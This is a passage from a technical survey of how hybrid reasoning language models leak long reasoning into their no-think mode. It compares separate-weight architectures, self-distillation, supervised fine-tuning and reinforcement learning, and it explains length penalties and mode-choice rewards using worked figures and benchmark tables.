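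Wang and colleagues explain leakage with what they call the interference hypothesis. Both modes use the same weights, and long responses produce much stronger training signals than short ones, so in mixed training the long examples dominate and the model struggles to learn the short style. Two-phase training helps because the model learns to reason first and then learns when to answer without reasoning.

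In a follow-up, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, put part of this argument into mathematics. Let $g_S$ be the gradient of the loss on short examples and $g_L$ the gradient on long ones, with weights $p_S$ and $p_L$ in the total loss. After one small training step of size $\eta$, the loss on short examples changes by about

$$-\eta\left(p_S\,\lVert g_S\rVert^2 + p_L\, g_S \cdot g_L\right)$$

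The first term is the improvement from the short examples. The second term counteracts this improvement if the two gradients point in opposing directions, and this effect grows with the weight of the long examples.

Going by the lengths on MATH500, a long response has about ten times as many tokens as a short one. If the training software averages the loss over all tokens, a dataset with equal numbers of each would give the long responses roughly 90% of the weight. If the gradients of the short and long examples are equally large, a step with this weighting makes the short mode worse whenever their cosine similarity is below −0.11. With equal weights, a step would never do so. An easy remedy may be to average the loss within each response first, so that a short response counts as much as a long one.

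Wang and colleagues say they have not tested the hypothesis directly. They could do so by recording both gradients during mixed and two-phase training and checking whether the gradients conflict more in mixed training. Other explanations are possible. A marker, like the question, probably matters most at the start of a response. If the model later reaches an awkward result, it may start checking its work because checking usually followed such results in training, whatever the marker was.

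### Separate weights for each mode

If shared weights are the problem, the model could use separate weights for each mode. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Path-Lock Expert, which Wang and colleagues proposed in April 2026, keeps one attention part per layer but has two copies of the feed-forward part, one for think mode and one for no-think mode. The last marker in the prompt determines which copy the model uses for the whole response. In training, a short example updates the no-think copy and the shared parts but does not change the think copy. The model uses about 1.67 times as much memory as the original, but no more computation per token.

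The clearest comparison uses Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a single-mode version of Qwen3. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 27,000 long and 27,000 short responses, once as an ordinary hybrid model with their earlier recipe and once with separate feed-forward parts. The table gives accuracy, average tokens and reflection words per answer in no-think mode. The starting model has no such mode, so its column shows its default behavior.

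| Benchmark | Starting model | Ordinary hybrid | Path-Lock Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3%, 9,932, 2.06 | 35.3%, 8,665, 6.01 | 44.7%, 4,101, 0.35 |
| MATH500 | 94.5%, 1,813, 0.36 | 83.3%, 1,040, 0.15 | 82.4%, 702, 0.05 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.3%, 445, 0.14 | 46.0%, 2,514, 5.34 | 45.9%, 736, 0.23 |
| MMLU science and maths | 87.5%, 296, 0.05 | 86.7%, 264, 0.06 | 86.6%, 180, 0.02 |

GPQA-Diamond is the most informative row on whether training overrides a habit of brevity, because the starting model answered its questions briefly by default. Ordinary hybrid training made the answers more than five times as long even in no-think mode, so the marker did not keep them brief. With separate weights, the answers grew by about two thirds and accuracy was the same. On the AIME, separate weights halved the length and cut reflection words by a factor of 17, while think-mode accuracy stayed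 at about 60%.

On MATH500, both fine-tuned models score more than ten points below the starting model. Separate weights reduce leakage, but the no-think copy still learns its style from the short training examples. It can also lose some of the original model's ability.

Another experiment compared Path-Lock Expert with models trained for a single mode, all starting from the pretrained Qwen3-4B. On MATH500, its no-think answers averaged 368 tokens and 64.5% accuracy, against 358 tokens and 64.3% for a model trained only on short responses, so the separation between modes was almost complete. The experiment didn't include an ordinary hybrid model, so it's unclear how much of the separation came from the architecture. The group also reports large gains for Qwen2.5-7B, but the baseline figures repeat those of the 2025 paper, which makes the Qwen3 comparison more reliable.

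Some leakage remains because the modes still share attention weights. It was lowest, at 0.02 reflection words per AIME answer, when the starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It was highest, at 0.39, when the starting model was the hybrid Qwen3-4B, since a model that already reasons at length is harder to train not to.

### How recent models set reasoning length

Models evaluated in 2026 offer thinking in several ways. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested 21 open models that handle images and other media as well as text, 13 of which have an official thinking mode. The Qwen3.5 models can switch thinking on or off, with an empty thinking block switching it off, as in Qwen3. Google's Gemma 4 has a thinking flag, and Qwen3.8-27B adds a line to the prompt that sets the level of reasoning effort. Qwen3-Omni comes as separate Thinking and Instruct models.

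The researchers also gave models the thinking prompt with an empty thought. For Qwen3.5, this is the same as switching thinking off. Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma models were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate on images and video with the empty thought than with thinking switched off. In these models, the thinking setting seems to change how the model answers as well as whether it thinks first.

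Capping thinking tokens is another option, though it can reduce accuracy. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of models must cooperate to defuse a bomb. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of games with thinking off, 30.6% with up to 4,096 thinking tokens and 59.7% with no cap. Small models may need a cap anyway. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B that sometimes never stopped reasoning, so its team imposed a 32,000-token limit. The team suspects that the smallest models had too little training on their own responses.

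The Qwen team moved away from hybrid models for a time. After the hybrid Qwen3-4B, it released Qwen3-4B-Instruct as a separate model without a thinking switch, but the later Qwen3.5 models have the switch again. The team may have split the modes to avoid leakage, or because separate models are easier to tune for different users. The releases alone don't show which reason mattered.

Separate models don't guarantee brevity either. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct averages 9,932 tokens on the AIME but only 296 on MMLU's science and maths questions, with no marker specifying which style to use. Adding Qwen3's no-think flag to the prompt had little effect. On the AIME, it shortened answers to 7,950 tokens and lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 56.7%, while accuracy on the other three benchmarks changed by at most 0.3 points.

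## Training on responses the model produces itself

Hybrid models learn their short answers from a larger model or an older dataset, and they can lose their own way of answering briefly in the process. An alternative is on-policy training, in which the model writes its own training responses ("policy" means a model's current way of responding). SFT most strongly raises the probability of tokens that the model was unlikely to produce, which are common in another model's text but rare in its own. Training on its own text should therefore change the model less and preserve more of its original habit of answering briefly.

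### Measuring how far a model moves

The usual measure of such change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_r P(r)\,\log\frac{P(r)}{Q(r)}$$

Here $P(r)$ is the probability of response $r$ before training and $Q(r)$ is its probability afterwards. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if training changes none of these probabilities, and large if it makes a common response rare.

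Suppose a model answers a question briefly 95% of the time and at length 5% of the time. If training changes this to 60% and 40%, the divergence is

$$0.95 \log\frac{0.95}{0.60} + 0.05 \log\frac{0.05}{0.40} = 0.437 - 0.104 = 0.33$$

If training reverses the original odds, to 5% brief and 95% long, it is

$$0.95 \log\frac{0.95}{0.05} + 0.05 \log\frac{0.05}{0.95} = 2.80 - 0.15 = 2.65$$

The second change is about eight times as large. (The order of $P$ and $Q$ matters. Swapping them gives 0.56 for the first change.)

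An average KL divergence doesn't show which questions a model has changed on. A model that reverses its odds on one question in eight and stays the same on the other seven has an average of 0.33, and so does a model that moves to 60/40 on every question. The first might be reasoning at length only on hard questions, which is what developers want, while the second has become less brief on every question.

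In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) give an example of how little a model changes when trained on its own text. They fine-tuned R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 800 of its own correct solutions. Its accuracy fell from 54.8% to 51.0% on the 2024 AIME and from 92.2% to 90.9% on MATH500.

A model trained on its own responses without any selection would not change on average, because the updates would cancel out. On-policy methods therefore need a way to favour some responses over others. Reinforcement learning does this with a reward for the whole response, while self-distillation uses a teacher that scores every token.

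### A model as its own teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, describe a version that learns from demonstrations, meaning example responses:

1. The model, as student, answers a question without help.
2. A second copy, the teacher, gets the question and a demonstration, with an instruction to write its own response, including the thinking process.
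3. The teacher doesn't actually write one. It processes the student's answer and computes, at each position, its own probabilities for the next token.
4. A training step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher changes slowly as training goes on.

This only works if the demonstration improves the teacher without making it very different from the original model. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples without a demonstration and 100% with one. The teacher's responses had a KL divergence of 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the demonstrations with SFT.

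Shenfeld and colleagues also tested what happens to a reasoning model when the training data contain only short answers. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions whose answers included no chain of thought:

| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 31.2% | 4,612 |
| After SFT | 23.5% | 3,273 |
| After self-distillation | 43.7% | 4,180 |

Supervised fine-tuning shortened responses by 29% and made them less accurate, which is a milder form of the collapse in reasoning traces that Twist and colleagues found. Self-distillation shortened responses by only 9% and raised accuracy by 12.5 points.

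The experiment showed self-distillation preserving a habit of long reasoning despite short training data, but did not test whether it would keep a chat model brief when the training data is long. The method might work equally well in that direction. However, Shenfeld and colleagues say that turning a non-reasoning model into one that writes out explicit reasoning "proved difficult", though they give no figures. Self-distillation might therefore keep a chat model brief simply by failing to teach it long reasoning.

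It also takes about four times as long as SFT and needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On science questions, a 3B model scored lower than it did with SFT, while a 14B model scored seven points higher.

As a side effect, students sometimes copied openings like "Based on the text" from the teacher, although their own prompts contained no such text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss stopped this without lowering accuracy. The copying bears on the conjecture that a response's opening words set its style.

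### What the teacher has in its prompt

Self-distillation doesn't always preserve long reasoning either. Kim and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 problems that it found difficult, with different amounts of help in the prompt:

| Help in the prompt | Score | Average tokens | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its thinking block | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
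| Full solution, including the thinking | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model that has the full reasoning in its prompt writes a short, confident solution because it has little left to work out. A student trained to imitate that model copies its confidence without having the solution in its own prompt. When Kim and colleagues used full solutions in on-policy self-distillation, the same model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by about 40%. Supervised fine-tuning on 800 short solutions written with the reasoning in the prompt lowered accuracy even more, from 54.8% to 20.2% on AIME and from 92.2% to 65.5% on MATH500, even though every solution was correct and the model had written them all itself.

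So the text has to come from the same model and be something that model would plausibly write without help.

This may explain why Olmo's medical responses stayed long, since the medical demonstrations contained answers but no reasoning, like those in the middle row of the table. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) similarly reports that a brief hint changed response length less than a full demonstration did, and that students picked up the teacher's shorter responses more reliably than its accuracy. In *Purified OPSD* (2026), self-distillation gave four long-reasoning models small, short-lived gains at best.

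### A long-reasoning teacher for a brief student

The closest available test of the direct case uses the two modes of Qwen3. In the method from *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the teacher has a reference solution in its prompt, and the student has only the problem. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* repeats this with the student in no-think mode and the teacher in think mode, so a student that answers fairly briefly learns from a teacher that reasons at length. The researchers also varied whether the teacher could think and whether it had the solution. These are the no-think results for Qwen3-8B on three sets of competition problems:

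| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 3,580 |
| SFT | 50.0% | 14,456 |
| Self-distillation, think-mode teacher with solution | 33.1% | 9,750 |
| Self-distillation, think-mode teacher without solution | 44.6% | 15,493 |
| Self-distillation, no-think teacher with solution | 19.5% | 5,384 |
| Reinforcement learning in no-think mode | 23.7% | 4,355 |

The student's no-think answers became about three to four times as long with a think-mode teacher, although the student trained only on responses it had written itself. In 31% to 40% of these answers, the student wrote the marker that closes a thinking block, even though the prompt had already closed the block. The original model never did this. The effect was larger for Qwen3-14B, whose no-think answers grew from 3,341 tokens to 19,456 when the teacher had no solution. Its original think-mode answers averaged only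 16,757.

A model that answers briefly by default can lose that habit in on-policy training if the teacher reasons at length. The student writes the text, but the teacher's probabilities determine which tokens become more likely. A teacher in thinking mode gives "wait" a high probability wherever it would have checked its own work.

Qwen3 already had a think mode, so the student may have been reusing an existing style rather than learning a new one. This makes the result weaker evidence than a test on an ordinary chat model. The study also included only hard problems, so it doesn't show whether a student that uses long reasoning on these would still answer grade-school questions in a few lines, which would be the ideal outcome.

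The same study casts some doubt on whether self-distillation preserves other abilities. Shenfeld's team reported no significant loss on general benchmarks, but in this study, training Qwen3-8B on one science subject with a different self-distillation method lowered its average accuracy in the other domains by 7 to 17 points, depending on the subject. Reinforcement learning on the same subjects raised that average by about one point.

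### Learning to answer from unfinished reasoning

Self-distillation can also make a reasoning model less dependent on its long reasoning. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, start with a model that already reasons at length. A frozen copy writes a full reasoning trace and an answer. The student sees the same trace cut off at a random point and learns to match the probabilities that the frozen copy gave the answer after the full trace. The loss covers only the answer, so the student is not directly trained to reason.

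The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on each of several datasets and then limited its thinking tokens. When a model reached the limit, the software closed the thinking block and allowed 200 more tokens for the answer. Each table cell gives the accuracy before and after training. Dolci is a harder set of mathematics problems.

| Thinking tokens allowed | GSM8K | MATH500 | Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|
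| 128 | 26.3% → 63.5% | 21.2% → 25.8% | 9.3% → 11.8% |
| 256 | 54.7% → 86.3% | 26.0% → 35.2% | 9.9% → 13.2% |
| 1,024 | 91.6% → 93.0% | 67.0% → 76.0% | 13.2% → 17.2% |
| 8,192 | 94.5% → 93.6% | 91.4% → 91.2% | 34.2% → 24.2% |

The biggest gains are on GSM8K with 128 or 256 tokens, about as many as an ordinary chat model needs for a whole answer. The model may have moved some of its working into the 200 answer tokens, but the response would still be short.

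On Dolci, the model lost ten points when it had the full 8,192 tokens. It had learned to commit to an answer early, which does little harm on questions that need little work. Silvestri and Cetin report that their trained models also reason more briefly without a tight limit. So the method shortens long reasoning that a model has already learned, much like the methods Liu and colleagues applied after SFT, and doesn't preserve a chat model's original answers.

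### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the most common kind of on-policy training. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared it with SFT on the same mathematics problems, starting from the pretrained Qwen3-14B. For SFT, they trained one model on correct responses that Qwen3-32B wrote in think mode, and another on correct responses it wrote in no-think mode. For reinforcement learning, the model being trained wrote its own responses and earned a reward for correct answers.

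| Model | Mathematics, average | Following instructions (IFEval) | Four non-reasoning tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 27.7% | 69.2% | 45.7% |
| SFT on think-mode responses | 49.8% | 42.3% | 21.1% |
| SFT on no-think responses | 32.3% | 41.4% | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 70.0% | 53.2% |

Reinforcement learning improved mathematics scores the most and didn't lower scores on the other tests. Both SFT models got much worse at following instructions, even the one trained on "no-think" responses, which contain no long reasoning. So the damage doesn't come only from length, and another model's text seems to be disruptive even when it is fairly short. On IFEval prompts, the no-think model's KL divergence from the base model was 0.283 nats, compared with only 0.019 for the reinforcement-learning model.

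One example shows the long style spreading well outside mathematics. Asked for an email telling a boss that the writer is quitting, the model trained on think-mode responses filled its reply with "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". At 158 positions in the reply, it chose a token that the base model would have ranked differently. The reinforcement-learning model did so at 14. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a longer reply has more positions to count, but the reflection words are clear enough. (Some of the benchmark losses may be unreadable answers, as in Liu and colleagues' tests. On a test of detecting hallucinations, this SFT model scored 2.3%.)

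These models were trained from a pretrained model, so they had no chat default to lose. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) started from a chat model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained dozens of copies on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with many settings, and tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Among copies with the same accuracy on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning lost much less performance on the unrelated benchmarks than those trained with SFT.

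To find out why, they used a network small enough to train many times. It learned to label pictures of digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit, so there were many ways to be right. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.71 for the language models. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

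The type of algorithm did not matter in itself. The small network forgot even less with SFT than with reinforcement learning when the SFT labels were chosen to minimize KL divergence. Training the chat model on its own correct responses worked about as well as full reinforcement learning, whereas a method that used other models' good and bad responses caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

There is a mathematical reason for this. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that if one samples from a model and keeps only the correct responses, the result is the closest distribution to the original that is always correct. (Here they measure closeness with the new distribution first in the KL formula.) For a model that answers briefly 95% of the time, the consequences look like this, with invented accuracies:

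| Question | Short answers correct | Long answers correct | Share of long answers among the correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 98% | 5% |
| Medium | 50% | 90% | 9% |
| Hard | 1% | 40% | 68% |

The model keeps answering the easy question briefly because longer reasoning wouldn't improve the result, and it switches to long reasoning on the hard one. This is almost exactly the selectivity that question-free fine-tuning aims for. The switch depends on the model already reasoning at length occasionally, because selection can't favour responses that never occur. This example also treats each question separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them.

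### Longer answers without long demonstrations

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that on-policy training can also weaken a model's habit of answering briefly. They trained Qwen3-8B in no-think mode on mathematics problems, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. On 90 AIME problems, accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43, average response length from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and reflection words from 1.3 to 13 per response. The 4B and 1.7B models changed in the same direction.

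The model hadn't trained on a single long demonstration. Zhu and colleagues argue that it was partly going back to its own think mode, in which it scores 0.74. They tested this by exchanging activations between the original model and the trained one:

1. They had the original model process the same responses with the think prompt and with the no-think prompt, and found eight directions in its activations that separate the two modes.
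2. The trained model then wrote new responses, while the original model processed the same tokens.
3. At nearly every layer, they replaced the trained model's values along those eight directions with the original model's values, and left everything else alone.

In this experiment, the original model scored 0.189 and the trained model scored 0.411. The exchange lowered the trained model's score to 0.244, removing 75% of the gain, and shortened its responses from 7,000 tokens to 4,200. Exchanging values along eight random directions made almost no difference, while exchanging them along the eight directions in which activations vary most removed 22% of the gain. In the opposite exchange, giving the original model the trained model's values produced half of the improvement without any training.

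The likely cause is how the training method, GRPO, weights responses. For each question, the model wrote five responses, which earned +1 if correct and −1 if wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one of the five responses is correct, it gets a weight of +1.79 and the others get −0.45 each. If all five are correct, or all wrong, the weights are zero.

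This calculation doesn't include length, but correct responses resembled think mode slightly more than wrong responses to the same question, presumably because checking sometimes corrects a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues found that a single training step with these weights moved the model's activations slightly towards think mode, and that the shift disappeared when they shuffled the weights within each group. Over many steps, a small effect like this could add up to thousands of tokens.

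This doesn't really contradict *RL's Razor*, which measured forgetting by accuracy on other benchmarks. A model could keep all of its accuracy on those benchmarks and still double the length of its answers.

The size of the drift depends on the training. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, reinforcement learning on the same model in the same mode lengthened answers by only about a fifth, with a smaller gain in accuracy. But Kim and colleagues also saw a rapid increase in length, and answers grew longer when the training set contained more varied problems. A chat model with no think mode might drift more slowly, though R1-Zero learned to reason at length without one. Zhu's test questions all came from the AIME, a difficult maths competition, so some of the extra length was useful. The results don't show whether easy questions also got longer answers.

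### Rewards for brevity and for choosing the mode

If a reward for correct answers makes a model drift towards long reasoning, developers can add a cost for length. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and every 1,000 tokens cost 0.1. GRPO's scaling then has a useful effect, as three invented groups of five responses show:

| Group | Rewards | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: all correct, with 200, 200, 300, 300 and 2,000 tokens | 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.80 | +0.51, +0.51, +0.38, +0.38, −1.79 |
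| Hard: one correct with 5,000 tokens, four wrong with 300 | 0.50, then −0.03 each | +1.79, then −0.45 each |
| Harder: one correct with 12,000 tokens, four wrong with 300 | −0.20, then −0.03 each | −1.79, then +0.45 each |

On the easy question, a reward for correctness alone would give every response a weight of zero. With a small penalty for length, the rewards differ only by length, and the scaling turns that difference into a strong push against the long response. On the hard question, the long correct response still gets the highest possible weight. Training with this reward can therefore teach the model to answer briefly when that does no harm and to reason at length when that helps.

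The last row shows a case where this fails: a correct response longer than about 10,000 tokens gets a lower reward than a short wrong one, so training discourages the only response that solved the problem. Liu and colleagues' models averaged more than that length on AIME25 after ordinary SFT. A safer design would compare length only among correct responses.

Another approach is to make the signs of long reasoning costly. Kim and colleagues tried this with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mainly to find out whether reflection words matter for accuracy. They changed the GRPO weight $A_t$ of a token at position $t$ whenever that token was one of ten reflection words:

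$$\tilde{A}_t = \min(A_t,\, -0.5)$$

All other tokens kept their usual weight. In a correct response with a weight of +1.79, most tokens still become more likely, but every "wait" gets −0.5 and becomes less likely. In a wrong response with a weight of −0.45, "wait" also gets −0.5. If the response's weight is already −1.79, "wait" keeps that weight.

Adding the penalty to GRPO made responses shorter but also less accurate. The penalty doesn't account for difficulty, so the model loses its checks on hard problems along with the pointless ones on easy problems. GRPO without the penalty didn't have this effect, which is fairly good evidence that some of the reflection is useful.

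Kim and colleagues also summarize two gentler methods. GFPO samples larger groups of responses and selects from them by length and efficiency, which removes 46% to 85% of the lengthening that GRPO causes on science and coding benchmarks. OPSDC is a form of self-distillation in which only the teacher is told to be concise, and it cuts the tokens used on MATH500 by 57% to 59%. OPSDC is perhaps the most natural fit for a chat model that has learned to reason at length, because the teacher's brevity comes from the model itself.

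Reinforcement learning can also train a model to choose whether to think before answering, as in Thinkless and similar methods, which Zhu and colleagues cite. In the simplest version, the model answers some questions with thinking and some without. A correct answer earns 1, and any answer without thinking earns a small bonus, say 0.05. If the model has a 95% chance of answering a grade-school question correctly without thinking and a 97% chance with it, the expected rewards are 1.00 and 0.97, so it learns to skip the thinking. If the chances on an olympiad problem are 20% and 60%, the expected rewards are 0.25 and 0.60, so it learns to think.

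The size of the bonus sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a short answer, here five percentage points. But the bonus depends only on the mode, so a no-think answer of 7,000 tokens gets the same bonus as one of 200. A developer would probably also need to penalize length within the no-think mode, or the reward for correct answers could make no-think answers longer, as it did in Qwen3-8B.
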